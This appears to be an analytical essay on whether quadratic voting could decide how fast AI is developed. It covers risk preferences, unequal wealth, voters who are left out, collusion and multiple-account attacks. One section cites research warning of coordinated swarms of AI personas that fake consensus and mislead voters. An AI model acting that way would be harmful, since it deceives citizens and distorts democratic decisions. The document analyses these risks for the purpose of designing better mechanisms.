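People may want different speeds because they expect different consequences or value them differently. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), by the economist Charles Jones, uses a model to show how much either difference can matter. In the model's simplest version, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society decides how many years to run AI before stopping for good. At the start, a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption.

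Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption and puts 1% of the value of life at risk, so it is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of relative risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1, a year of life is worth 6 + ln *c* times a year's consumption, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of its starting level. This reaches 10 when ln *c* = 4, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. If the coefficient is 2, the ratio is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 after 4.5 years.

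| Risk aversion | Believed risk of extinction per year | Preferred time running AI | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 40 years | 33% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.5 years | 4% |
| 3 | 1% | 2.4 years | 2% |
| 1 | 2% | None | 0% |

People who all put the risk at 1% can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to run AI for two years or forty. Quadratic voting is meant to weigh such differences. But someone with a risk aversion of 1 would go from wanting 40 years of AI to wanting none, with no change in their values, if they came to believe the risk was 2% a year. Jones also considers AI that helps people live longer. Even quite risk-averse people might then accept much greater risks, because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does.

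Willingness to pay depends on beliefs as well as values, so people who are confidently wrong will also buy votes based on their error. Suppose 100 people would each gain $10,000 from faster AI and count a catastrophe as a loss of $1 million. Ninety-eight of them think going faster adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, so speed is worth $10,000 − $1,000 = $9,000 to each of them. The other two think it adds 50 percentage points, so each would pay up to $490,000 to go slower.

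Speed wins by 98 votes to two under majority rule, but caution wins under quadratic voting because the two cautious voters have $980,000 at stake between them and the other 98 have only $882,000. If the true figure is 0.1 points, two mistaken people have overruled 98 who were right, but if it is 50, they have prevented a disaster that nobody else saw coming. Quadratic voting could also let two people who were confident that faster AI would save their lives outvote 98 who would each pay $9,000 for a slower pace.

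In this example, quadratic voting follows the average belief about the risk, while majority rule follows the median belief. An average uses more information, but a few extreme estimates can dominate it. The credit version would limit the effect of those estimates, since nobody can spend more than their budget, however certain they are.

### When votes pool information

Different beliefs can be useful if each person knows something that others do not. The theorem on two-way votes excludes this possibility, but Weyl discusses it briefly. He argues that if people want the same thing and differ only in what they know, quadratic voting can pool more information than ordinary voting because people can show how strong their evidence is. However, each person pays for votes that benefit everyone, so some may buy too few and leave the expense to others.

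Quadratic voting may also pool information better when people's interests differ. In an ordinary vote, evidence matters only if it persuades someone to change sides. Suppose one of the 98 people in the example learned that the added risk was 0.5 points instead of 0.1. Speed would still be worth $5,000 to that person, who would still vote for it in an ordinary vote but would buy about 44% fewer votes under quadratic voting. Weyl constructed an example in which these adjustments reveal the truth and majority voting does not, but he found the general problem too difficult to solve.

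This argument depends on people judging the strength of their own evidence sensibly. The number of votes someone buys does not show whether their confidence comes from years of research or from a video they saw that morning. If many people saw the same video, their errors would not average out in a larger electorate.

A better payment rule will not fully solve the problem. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (2024) considers a choice much like the dial, in which losses grow with the square of the distance and people have private information that matters to everyone. Payments have to discourage people from misreporting either their preferences or their information. The paper proves that if payments depend only on what people report, no rule can always do this and also choose the efficient level. It proposes making payments depend partly on evidence that arrives after the decision.

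Another approach is to separate forecasts from preferences. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) studies a two-stage process that combines predictions about the options with a quadratic vote on them. To apply this to AI, people could first forecast how each speed would affect the risk of an accident, then vote after seeing the forecasts. Organisers could reward accurate forecasts of events such as minor accidents or new drug approvals, but not of human extinction. They also could not check forecasts about the speeds voters rejected, because those speeds would never be tried.

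A ballot can also leave some questions of fact open by attaching conditions to the options. Under limits like those OpenAI proposed, developers could move ahead once they had shown that their safeguards worked. Someone who expects that proof to take a month and someone who expects it to take ten years might both vote for such a condition. They would still have to agree on what evidence is good enough and who should judge it.

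### People without a vote

Even a perfect voting rule adds up value only for the people who take part. Suppose a policy affects 100 people, but only four live in the country that is voting. If each of the four would pay $100 for faster AI and each of the other 96 would pay $5 for slower AI, the vote would favor faster AI, which is worth $400 to the voters, even though slower AI is worth $480 to everyone else. If the preferences were reversed, the same vote would slow AI down even though faster development had the greater total value.

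In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* called for people around the world to decide democratically on the limits on AI systems. The company said it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. A quadratic vote could be held worldwide, but if votes were bought with money, people in poor countries would have very little weight.

Future people cannot vote in any country. A catastrophe would harm them, but earlier discoveries could leave them healthier and richer, so including them would not automatically favour caution. If faster AI increases the risk of extinction, the result also depends on whether preventing someone from ever existing counts as a loss to that person. Voters can buy extra votes on behalf of their grandchildren or strangers abroad, but those votes reflect how much the voters care, not how much those people have at stake.

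A government could appoint trustees to vote for future people and foreigners. Someone would have to decide how many votes the trustees get and how the people they represent would want to vote. This raises Dahl's problem again, because outsiders would be judging how strongly other people feel.

### What one country can control

Voters in one country can directly set only the speed of AI development within their own borders. Suppose the world's speed is the average of the speed in the voting country and the speed everywhere else, and the rest of the world is at 6. Someone who wants a world speed of 4 should vote for 2 at home, and someone who wants 8 should vote for 10. Even a complete halt at home would lower the world's speed only to 3, so someone who wants 2 cannot get it. Votes on a national speed can therefore look much more extreme than the voters' actual preferences.

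Other countries may also react. If they speed up by half a unit for every unit that the voting country slows down, each unit of national slowdown reduces the world's speed by only a quarter of a unit. If they match the slowdown, the world's speed falls by a full unit. Likewise, a country that speeds up has much more effect on the world's speed if its rivals speed up in response than if they slow down.

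Willingness to pay for a national policy therefore depends heavily on what people expect other countries to do. Someone who shares President Trump's concern about China could oppose a slowdown at home but support one that applied to both countries. Companies face a similar problem. Constantin reports that OpenAI said its September pause in training its most capable models had "a real competitive cost" and argued that without shared rules cautious companies would fall behind. A ballot that offered only "slow down" or "keep the pace" would group people who oppose any slowdown with people who oppose slowing down alone. Adding a third option, "slow down if other countries do", would let voters show which view they hold.

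## Unequal wealth and what willingness to pay measures

A person may be willing to pay a lot for a policy because they care about it a great deal or because they are rich. Quadratic voting with real money treats both cases the same way. In the original example, each of the forty B supporters would pay three times as much as each of the sixty A supporters. If the forty feel three times as strongly, quadratic voting corrects a mistake that majority rule would make. But if all 100 people feel equally strongly and the forty are simply richer, majority rule picks the outcome that does more for people's well-being, and quadratic voting overturns it.

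### Dollars and well-being

Let *h* be the difference that winning makes to a person's well-being, and let *m* be the difference that one more dollar makes. The person's willingness to pay is then *h*/*m*, at least when they are paying for a small change in the chance of winning. Under quadratic voting, people buy votes in proportion to *h*/*m*, not *h*.

Eguia and Xefteris proved that, in a large electorate, the side with the larger sum of *h*/*m* almost always wins. Their theorem allows any relationship between a person's wealth and preferences, but it assumes that each voter's wealth and stake are independent of everyone else's. The formal version also assumes that everyone's wealth lies between fixed limits above zero. Total willingness to pay and total well-being are sure to favour the same side only if a dollar matters equally to everyone.

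Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth. A dollar then matters in inverse proportion to a person's wealth, so losing 1% of their wealth hurts a rich person and a poor person equally. Suppose that sixty A supporters have $50,000 each, forty B supporters have $200,000 each, and each of the 100 values winning as much as 1% of their wealth. Each A supporter would pay about $500 and each B supporter about $2,000, for totals of about $30,000 for A and $80,000 for B.

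If a vote has a 0.2% chance of changing the result, each A supporter buys half a vote and each B supporter buys two. B wins by 80 votes to 30, although A has more supporters and more total well-being at stake. In effect, the side with more total wealth wins, since A's 60 supporters have $3 million between them and B's 40 have $8 million. B could be faster AI, if its supporters expect their investments to benefit, or slower AI, if they want to protect well-paid jobs.

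The poorer voters can easily afford more votes. Each spends 25 cents, and matching a B supporter would cost $4. They stop at half a vote because, given the small chance of changing the result, the money is worth more to them elsewhere.

Eguia and Xefteris apply the same assumption to American household incomes in 2019. Income was $142,000 at the 80th percentile and $28,000 at the 20th, so the richer household would have about five times as much influence for the same stake in well-being. The gap would be larger if extra money lost its value faster. With a risk aversion of 2, rather than the logarithm's 1, people with four times the wealth would pay 16 times as much for the same stake.

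Quadratic voting can still do better than majority rule when one side is wealthier than the other. The next table leaves each person's wealth unchanged but varies how much the result matters to the sixty.

| Each A supporter's stake in well-being, relative to each B supporter's | Better for total well-being | Majority rule picks | Quadratic voting picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | B | A | B |
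| Equal | A | A | B |
| Twice as much | A | A | B |
| Three times as much | A | A | A |

Majority rule gives the wrong result in the first row, and quadratic voting does in the second and third. At these levels of wealth, quadratic voting gives the wrong result whenever each of the sixty has between two-thirds and eight-thirds as much at stake as each of the forty.

The problem largely disappears if rich and poor people are spread evenly across the two sides. Suppose that on each side 60% of people have $50,000 each and 40% have $200,000, and that the result matters twice as much to each B supporter as to each A supporter. A is then worth $66,000 to its supporters and B is worth $88,000, which is the same ratio as the two sides' stakes in well-being. In a vote on AI, the problem therefore depends mainly on whether rich and poor people want different speeds.

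### One rich buyer or many

The squared price does restrain a single very rich person. Posner and Weyl point out that if 1,000 poor people each spend $1 on one vote, a rich person would have to spend more than $1 million to outvote them.

The same calculation works on a national scale. Suppose one person would pay up to $100 billion to change AI policy, in either direction. That would buy the square root of 100 billion votes, or about 316,000, so a margin of that size is enough to deter them. Ten million voters could produce that margin by each buying about 0.03 of a vote, which would cost a tenth of a cent per person and about $10,000 in total. In the theory of extremists described earlier, the margin settles near the level that deters the person with the most at stake on the losing side.

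A large group of rich people faces no such barrier. If 10,000 of them wanted to overcome the same margin, each would need about 32 votes, at a cost of $1,000. A million of them would need about a third of a vote each, for 10 cents. They do not have to coordinate, because each person simply buys the number of votes that their own willingness to pay justifies. (People can also split a purchase deliberately, which is a form of collusion.)

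Posner and Weyl reply that rich people are often on both sides of an issue, so their votes cancel out. They give the example of climate policy, on which American billionaires have financed opposing campaigns, but they also cite research suggesting that the wealthiest Americans tend to agree with one another. On AI, shareholders in the leading developers might gain from speed, while owners of businesses that AI could replace might gain from delay. Quadratic voting would favour whichever group had more money at stake, along with any poorer people who agreed with it.

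### Paying to avoid death

Willingness to pay is a particularly awkward measure when lives are at stake, because people cannot pay more than they have, but no such limit applies to the compensation they might demand for accepting a danger.

Suppose a person with $50,000 thinks a 1 in 10,000 chance of death is about as bad as losing 1% of their wealth. As before, well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, and money is worth nothing to the person after death. The table shows the most they would pay to avoid various risks and the least they would accept to bear them.

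| Added risk of death | Most they would pay to avoid it | Least they would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $498 | $503 |
| 0.1% | $4,758 | $5,264 |
| 1% | $31,606 | $87,294 |
| 10% | $49,998 | $3.3 billion |
| 100% | Almost $50,000 | No amount is enough |

The two figures are nearly the same for small risks, but for large risks the choice between them can determine which outcome counts as efficient. Suppose that faster AI would expose 1,000 such people to a 10% risk of death and earn its developer $60 million. The 1,000 people would pay at most $50 million to prevent it, so going ahead is efficient if they have to pay for safety. If the developer has to compensate them instead, $60 million would be far too little, so going ahead is inefficient.

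The same problem arises for 1,000 patients who have a 10% chance of dying unless faster AI produces a cure. They would pay at most $50 million for speed, which is less than the $60 million a company would lose from it, but they would demand more than $60 million to accept a delay. Willingness to pay cannot settle who is entitled to what, so someone has to decide that before the vote.

In a large electorate, quadratic voting partly avoids the limit because each person pays only for a tiny change in the probability of the outcome. People buy votes at the rate they would pay to avoid very small risks, here about $500 for each 0.01%. At that rate, a 10% risk counts as $500,000 per person, ten times their wealth, and the 1,000 people outvote the developer.

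Their influence still depends on how rich they are. Someone with $200,000 and the same fear of death would count for about $2 million. Posner and Weyl note that cost-benefit analysis would in principle value rich people's lives more highly for the same reason, but that regulators use a single figure for everyone. The money version of quadratic voting doesn't correct for wealth in this way.

Eguia and Xefteris assume that the decision does not change how much people value money afterwards, which fails if the outcome could kill them. Suppose two voters both think losing the vote would kill them, but one expects to win and the other puts the chance of losing at 90%. If they leave nothing to heirs, the second voter has only a 10% chance of being alive to miss the money. That voter would buy about ten times as many votes as the first, even if both thought an extra vote was equally likely to matter.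 Quadratic voting would therefore give extra weight to people who expect to die, whether they fear an AI catastrophe or need a cure.

### The dispute over fairness

Posner and Weyl accept that the money version gives rich people more influence than a simple majority vote does, but argue that it would still lead to fairer policies overall, in part because rich people could not use it to take money from the poor. They imagine a plan to take $1 from everyone in the poorer half of the population and give $50 to everyone in the top 1%. A rich person would pay at most $49 to pass it, enough for seven votes. There are fifty poorer people for every rich person, and they could defeat the plan by buying half a vote each for 25 cents.

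However, if people buy votes in proportion to their stakes, the two sides should tie, because each has $50 at stake. The plan would fail only because collecting and distributing the money costs something. Quadratic voting is neutral about pure transfers in both directions, so a plan to take $50 from each rich person and give $1 to each of the fifty poorer people would fail for the same reason, although the money would do more good in the poorer people's hands.

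This matters for AI because a change in speed could move large sums between people. Suppose that faster development would earn shareholders $11 billion and cost workers $10 billion. Quadratic voting would approve it because the gains exceed the losses by $1 billion, regardless of who gained and who lost. It would also approve a slowdown that earned established firms $11 billion and cost their customers $10 billion.

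A defender of efficiency can reply that the winners could afford to compensate the losers, but quadratic voting does not arrange such compensation. A second quadratic vote on whether to pay it would also tie, since each dollar is worth as much to the people paying it as to those receiving it. Without compensation, the losers seem to have little reason to care that the winners could have afforded it.

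The efficient outcome can also change without anyone changing their opinion. Suppose the two sides in the logarithmic example swapped fortunes but kept their views on AI. A would then be worth $120,000 to its supporters, and B would be worth only $20,000 to its supporters. A critic would say that a good argument for or against faster AI should not depend on which side is rich.

One answer is to leave fairness to the tax system and use votes only to find efficient policies. Posner and Weyl argue that quadratic voting would itself support a good deal of redistribution, because people who do not know whether they will lose their jobs or fall ill want insurance, and some rich people care about the poor. Quadratic voting would count both motives at their full strength, whereas a bare majority could ignore them.

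This argument works best when people face similar risks. If nobody knew whose job AI would replace, everyone might support generous payments to those who lost theirs. Voters would then largely agree, so majority rule would also work well. In practice, a young translator and a landlord already know a lot about their prospects, and the landlord has little reason to pay for the translator's insurance. People born into poverty cannot insure themselves against it, because it has already happened.

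Another objection concerns equal citizenship rather than results. On this view, citizens own public decisions jointly and should have an equal opportunity to influence them. Unequal numbers of votes would be acceptable if everyone were equally rich, because someone who bought fewer votes could have bought more with the same sacrifice as anyone else. When wealth is unequal, paying for the same vote reduces a poor person's well-being more than a rich person's. If votes were so expensive that only rich people bought them, the rule would in practice take the vote away from everyone else.

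That extreme case is unlikely in a national vote, where most people would spend less than a cent. But the complaint about unequal sacrifice still applies, and the inequality still affects the result. Eguia and Xefteris likewise see a conflict with the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle that justice and power should be distributed differently in separate spheres of life.

Posner and Weyl answer that quadratic voting should be compared with the current political system, where money already buys influence through lobbying and campaign spending. Campaigners now aim much of their advertising at people who hardly care, because these people are cheap to persuade and each has a full vote. Under quadratic voting, people with weak preferences would buy very few votes, so campaigners would have less reason to target them. They also argue that keeping willingness to pay out of politics can shrink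 public services, because rich people then spend their money privately.

Their comparison with existing politics is reasonable, but they offer no direct evidence that quadratic voting would reduce other spending on influence. Rich people could buy votes and still lobby. Openly selling votes by law also differs from failing to keep money out of politics, because the state would be telling poorer citizens that it accepts their smaller influence. Defenders can point out that majority rule disadvantages poor people too, since someone with little money and a great deal at stake can never cast more than one vote.

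### What the remedies give up

The table shows how much various changes to the rule would help in the example of sixty and forty voters with equal stakes in well-being. Each A supporter casts one vote. The last row assumes that AI matters equally to every voter, relative to the other issues on the ballot.

| Rule | Votes for A | Votes for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared price in dollars, with or without equal refunds | 60 | 160 | B |
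| Fourth-power price in dollars | 60 | 63 | B |
| Squared price scaled to wealth | 60 | 40 | A |
| Equal credits | 60 | 40 | A |

Posner and Weyl emphasise equal refunds. They describe the power to influence public decisions as a new asset that poor people could sell to the rich for money they need more. In the example, the voters pay $175 in total, so each gets a refund of $1.75. An A supporter therefore ends up with an extra $1.50 after losing something worth $500.

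In larger electorates, the refund shrinks almost to nothing. The million voters in the earlier example spent 12 cents in total. Charging more for each vote may not raise much more money, because people would buy fewer votes. The refund can also move money from poor to rich. If the sixty poorer people each spent $4 on a question that the forty richer people ignored, everyone would receive about $2.40, including the forty who paid nothing.

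A steeper price reduces the influence of wealth. With a fourth-power price, Eguia and Xefteris calculate that the household with an income of $142,000 would have only 1.7 times as much influence as the one with $28,000, instead of five times. But, as explained earlier, a steep price also gives too little weight to differences in how much people care. It also doesn't change the winner in the example.

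Scaling the price to wealth removes the effect of wealth without weakening the effect of intensity. Eguia and Xefteris suggest dividing the price by the value of a dollar to the voter. If well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, someone with four times the wealth pays four times as much for the same number of votes. Each A supporter then pays 25 cents for half a vote and each B supporter pays $1, so both pay the same fraction of their wealth. Posner and Weyl mention a similar scheme in which people would pay a share of their income that rises with the square of their votes.

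The organisers then have to know everyone's finances and decide how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If the right risk aversion in the example were 2, charging the forty richer voters four times as much would be too little, because they would still buy four times as many votes each and win. People could also hide their wealth, and if the price depended on income, those with large fortunes but low incomes would get cheap votes. A government that set the scale would be making a moral judgement about how much rich and poor people's dollars matter, and either side of the AI question might gain from changing the scale.

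A wealth-scaled price also gives up efficiency measured in money. In the example, A wins, although everyone would have been better off if B had been adopted and the forty had together paid each of the sixty $750. This is a real loss only if someone would have arranged the payment.

Equal credits remove money from the vote, so no one has to know how rich people are or what a dollar is worth to them. They also answer most of the objection about equal citizenship, because people trade influence over one decision for influence over another on equal terms. Casella and Macé consider vote budgets more promising than vote markets, partly because theory and experiments suggest that budgets can help without being tailored to each situation.

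But credits give no extra weight to people who care more about every issue on the ballot. Credits also prevent a poor person from trading influence over AI for money, an option Posner and Weyl see as an advantage of the money version. They expect credits and income-based prices to be less efficient than dollar prices, but still much more efficient than majority rule.

Rich people could still spend money persuading others how to use their credits. Someone who cares little about any issue has as many credits as everyone else, so campaigners would again have a reason to target people with weak preferences.

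## Collusion and false identities

Under quadratic pricing, a given number of votes costs less when more people split the purchase. One person would pay about $100 billion for 316,000 votes, but a thousand people cooperating would pay about $100 million in total, because each could buy 316 votes for about $100,000. In general, *V* votes spread evenly over *n* people cost *V*²/*n*, and one person with *n* accounts gets the same discount.

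People with strong preferences therefore have a reason to get others to buy votes for them. *Will quadratic voting produce optimal public policy?* (Goodman and Porter, 2020) describes a proposal that would cost 200 people $1.01 each and bring one supporter $100 and three others $1 each. Everyone believes a vote has a 4% chance of changing the result. The opponents buy 4.04 votes between them. The supporter with $100 at stake buys two votes for $4 and the other three buy 0.06 votes between them, so the proposal fails, as it should.

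If the large supporter pays for 1.02 votes for each of the four, together they cast 4.08 votes for $4.16, and the proposal passes. (Goodman and Porter put the cost at about $4, which would buy slightly too few votes.) An extra 16 cents imposes a loss of $202 on the opponents for a gain of $103.

### How splitting multiplies votes

A group that buys votes for its members' joint benefit also has a reason to spend more. As explained earlier, someone voting alone with a stake of *x* and a pivotality of *p* buys *px*/2 votes, ignoring how much each vote helps everyone else on the same side. If *M* people with combined stakes of *X* agree to count one another's gains, a vote is worth *pX* to the group, so each member buys *pX*/2 votes, as many as all *M* would have bought in total if they had acted alone. The group therefore buys *M* times as many votes per dollar at stake.

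In the original example, with *p* at 0.002, the sixty A supporters buy 0.1 votes each and lose 12 votes to 6. If nine of them collude, each votes as if the group's $900 stake were their own, buying 0.9 votes for 81 cents. A then wins 13.2 votes to 12, although B is worth twice as much in total.

Equal credits prevent a group from spending more, but its members can still gain votes by supporting each other's causes. Suppose one voter cares only about AI, another cares only about housing, and each has 100 credits. Alone, each casts ten votes on their own issue. If both put 50 credits into each issue, each issue gets 7.07 votes from each voter, or 14.1 in all. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) proves that this even split is the best such a pair can do, and that it multiplies the votes for each voter's cause by the square root of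 2. By the same arithmetic, four voters with four separate causes could double the votes for each cause.

Georgescu and colleagues use a stricter definition of collusion, under which the group's total votes for each option stay the same, at least one member spends fewer credits and nobody is worse off. Even opponents can collude in this way. If one person casts three votes for a policy and another casts one against it, each can withdraw one vote without changing the difference. The first person then spends four credits instead of nine and the second spends none instead of one, so both have more to spend elsewhere.

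One person with many accounts gets these discounts without needing to trust anyone. A person with $100 can buy ten votes through one account, or 100 votes by spending $1 through each of 100 accounts. With a fixed sum of money, *n* accounts multiply a person's votes by the square root of *n*. With credits, each false account receives its own budget, so *n* accounts multiply the person's votes by *n*, as in an ordinary ballot.

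### How many colluders it takes

In the earlier example with a million voters, B is expected to win by 100 votes. Overturning that margin alone would cost an A supporter $10,000, which deters anyone with no more than that at stake. Two people working together would need only 50 votes each, for which each would pay $2,500. Eleven A supporters with $100 each at stake could buy 9.1 votes each for about $83 and overturn the result if nobody expected it, even though winning is worth $60 million more to B's side.

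Weyl estimated the numbers for an electorate the size of California's, using his model of the 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage. He assumed fat-tailed stakes with an index of 3 and a sharp cutoff at a tie. He also assumed the worst case, in which the colluders have the most at stake of anyone on their side, know one another's stakes and coordinate perfectly.

| Situation | Colluders needed to do serious harm | Accounts one person would need |
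|---|---|---|
| Quadratic voting, nobody expects it | 3–7 | One to two dozen |
| Quadratic voting, nobody expects it, and no member has a reason to defect | Nearly 100 | Does not apply |
| Quadratic voting, other voters expect it | About 1,000 | Hundreds of thousands |
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism | 2 | 2 |

Weyl admits that needing three to seven colluders is hardly better than needing two, which is enough to defeat the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. He defends quadratic voting by arguing that colluding groups have to be large, that their members may defect, and that other voters may react. Defection and reaction do not protect the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, because the two colluders pay nothing and other voters still do best to report their true stakes.

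Defection is a strong defence against collusion when the two sides' total stakes balance. Each of the nine colluders above pays 81 cents for votes worth only 18 cents to them, so each would rather let the others pay. Defection is a weaker defence when one side is clearly ahead, because the colluders then need one another. If one of the eleven A supporters dropped out, they would save $83 but lose an outcome worth $100. In Weyl's California model, a small group would include people with very different stakes, and some would not find their share worth paying, but in a group of nearly 100 each share is small enough that everyone would.

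The third defence works because voters who suspect a plot expect a closer result and buy more votes. Weyl estimates that if other voters expected the 100 strongest opponents of same-sex marriage to collude, inefficiency would rise from 0.058% to about 0.5%. A large group of voters can do this very cheaply. In the example with a million voters, deterring a thousand colluders with $100 each at stake takes a margin of 10,000 votes. Each B supporter would need to buy about a twentieth of a vote, which costs a quarter of a cent, and the whole electorate would spend about $1,200.

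If voters' stakes have a fixed maximum, as in the efficiency theorem, two colluders can be enough to distort the outcome when nobody expects them to collude. The risk that one of them will defect gives little extra protection. Most of the protection then has to come from the reaction of other voters, which Weyl finds is also stronger in this case.

### Organised groups in a vote on AI

A thousand strangers would struggle to organise a secret conspiracy, but many groups with an interest in AI's speed are already organised. Developers have employees and investors, and campaign groups have members and mailing lists. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) tracked election spending by AI super PACs, American campaign organisations that can raise and spend unlimited sums. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the results, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the two leading networks,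 Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York and who lost his primary.

The two networks take opposing sides on regulation. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November, which Public First called "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". In an ordinary election, such money has to persuade people who have one vote each, but under quadratic voting it could also buy votes. One person with $50.7 million could buy about 7,100 votes. If 10,000 cooperating people split the same sum, spending $5,070 each, they could buy about 712,000 votes, more than twice the margin that would deter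 a single buyer with $100 billion at stake.

A ban on paying for other people's votes would not remove the advantage of being organised. Goodman and Porter point out that a campaign can ask its richest supporters to pay for advertising and its other supporters to buy votes. If each dollar of advertising led other people to cast an extra tenth of a vote, a rich supporter should buy five votes for $25 and spend the rest on advertising, which would then bring in more votes per dollar. If advertising stayed equally effective, $10,000 spent this way would produce about 1,000 votes, instead of the 100 that the supporter could buy directly.

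Members of an organised group may also be less likely to defect than strangers. Yu and colleagues argue that voters who trade support only once have little reason to keep their promises, but that the prospect of future trades can give them one. They studied Optimism, a blockchain project where selected voters decide which past contributions to reward, and suggested changing the voters often. A country cannot change its voters in this way, and employers, investors and campaigners expect to deal with one another again.

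Yu and colleagues also simulated 10,000 rounds with 133 voters and 374 projects. Their index of how far an attack shifted the results was 0.013–0.018 for collusion between voters under quadratic voting. For comparable attacks, it was 0.04–0.07 when the median allocation decided a project's share and 0.4–0.5 when the mean did. These simulations tested the smallest workable attacks, such as one pair of colluding voters, so they are weak evidence about groups with thousands of members.

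People would probably expect some collusion in a vote on AI, so Weyl's figure of 1,000 may be more relevant than his figure of three to seven. But voters would also have to judge how large the colluding groups are and buy more votes in response. Kaplow and Kominers think social and psychological forces would mostly determine how people vote, rather than this kind of calculation. Organisers can also hide their supporters. According to Bot Mutiny, Sledge found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations.

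Collusion does not harm the result if both sides are equally good at it. If everyone belonged to a group of ten and bought ten times as many votes, the same side would win. But if one side had groups of 100 and the other had groups of ten, the first side would cast ten times as many votes per dollar at stake. The better organised side could favour either speed or caution. In *Collusion In Quadratic Voting*, the economist Robin Hanson worried that this advantage keeps growing with the size of the group. He first thought that the advantage stopped growing under ordinary voting, then corrected this because larger groups can also gain more by trading votes internally.

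Some people see nothing wrong with rewarding cooperation. In a LessWrong discussion, *quadratic voting and collusion*, one participant argues that a united group with 40% of voters should beat three groups of 20% that do not cooperate. Another replies that the three groups should win if they want similar things. If 40 people acted as one group under quadratic voting and 60 equally concerned opponents acted alone, the 40 would win by 1,600 votes to 60, assuming everyone thought each vote equally likely to change the outcome. Quadratic voting would then treat the 60 as if they hardly cared, and their inability to organise does not justify that.

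### False personas

Weyl thought that the authorities would notice one person using hundreds of thousands of accounts. AI makes this less certain for an online ballot. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of groups of AI agents that coordinate on their own, infiltrate communities and create a false appearance of consensus. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) finds that the components of such swarms, including memory and consistent personas, already exist, but that nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are widely used.

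A convincing persona cannot vote in an election that requires an identity document, but it can influence how other people vote. A swarm of personas could persuade one side that the contest was close and the other that it was hopeless. The first side would then buy more votes for the same stakes. False personas could also weaken the public's reaction to collusion by making a small organised group look like a broad movement.

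### Changing the price

The rising price creates the reward for splitting, so the organisers might try a different curve. If *v* votes cost *v* to the power *k*, splitting a purchase evenly among *n* people divides its total cost by *n* to the power *k* − 1. Together, a hundred people pay a hundredth of what one person would pay under the squared price, and a millionth under the fourth-power price. The steeper price restrains a rich person acting alone but rewards collusion far more. A commenter on Hanson's post points out that one vote per person is the extreme case, since nobody can buy a second vote at any price, and describes political parties as an attempt to codify collusion.

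Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, studied what happens when people can open accounts freely. Their subject is decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, which govern blockchain projects through votes by people who own the project's tokens. Under a quadratic rule, an account holding *w* tokens casts √*w* votes. Suppose that opening an account and voting with it costs *c* tokens in fees. The best number of tokens to put in each account is the one that maximises

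√*w* / (*w* + *c*),

the votes gained per token. The maximum is at *w* = *c*, so each account uses 2*c* tokens and casts √*c* votes. With a budget of *a* tokens, an attacker can cast about *a*/(2√*c*) votes. Twice the money therefore buys twice the votes, which is what the quadratic rule was supposed to prevent.

With a fee of one token per account, an attacker who splits 10,000 tokens across 5,000 accounts gets 5,000 votes, compared with about 100 from a single account. Raising the fee to four tokens only halves the attacker's votes, to 2,500. Bennett and colleagues prove that the same problem affects every rule that gives larger accounts fewer votes per token, including logarithmic rules. Fees and minimum balances change how many votes a token buys, but an attacker's votes still grow in proportion to the money spent. A fee that rose with each extra account could stop this, but only if the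 organisers knew which accounts belonged to the same person.

To see how much this matters in practice, Bennett and colleagues replayed the ten most recent completed votes at each of five DAOs. The next table shows the average cost of matching all the votes cast at one of them, Uniswap.

| Voting rule | Cost to an attacker with many accounts |
|---|---|
| One vote per token | $302.6 million |
| Square root of tokens | $74,900 |
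| Fourth root of tokens | $1,300 |

With the same $74,900 in one account, the attacker would have had only 1/259 of the votes needed under the square-root rule. Honest members who keep their tokens in one account get the full discount for large holdings, while the attacker avoids it. The calculation assumes that other members would vote as they did before, although a visible attack might prompt more of them to vote. Blockchain accounts are also much cheaper to create than false entries on an electoral register.

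### Identity checks and secret ballots

A reliable register limits each person to one account. Online organisations have tried to create one by scanning people's bodies, examining their social connections or collecting evidence from their other accounts. Bennett and colleagues point out that these methods can invade privacy, exclude people who cannot or will not enrol, and let people trade credentials. Their formula implies that, in the money version, an attacker who could borrow identities for $100 each would do best to spend another $100 on votes with each one, getting ten votes for $200. A budget of $50.7 million would then buy about 2.5 million votes.

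Bennett and colleagues suggest combining a quadratic vote with a second test, such as a separate vote under another rule or a minimum number of verified supporters. If a country required any change in AI policy to win both a quadratic vote and an ordinary majority, a small group of colluders could block a change but not impose one. The double requirement would also favour the existing pace of AI development, whether fast or slow. An intense minority could not change a policy that most people mildly preferred, even when the change was efficient.

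Checking documents at a polling place is a stronger safeguard against false identities, but it does not prevent collusion among real people. A secret ballot makes collusive agreements hard to enforce, as it does vote trading, because someone who takes $100 to cast ten votes could secretly spend $1 on one vote and keep the other $99. Goodman and Porter note that postal and internet voting weaken this protection by letting people prove how they voted.

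Quadratic voting also needs more secrecy than an ordinary ballot. Park and Rivest show in *Towards Secure Quadratic Voting* that organisers must not reveal how much each person spent, even without names. Suppose one vote costs a cent, and someone tells two like-minded voters to spend exactly $42.13 each. If that amount appears twice on a published list, that person can be fairly sure that both complied. Together, the two voters pay $84.26 for about 130 votes, which would cost a single voter $168.52.

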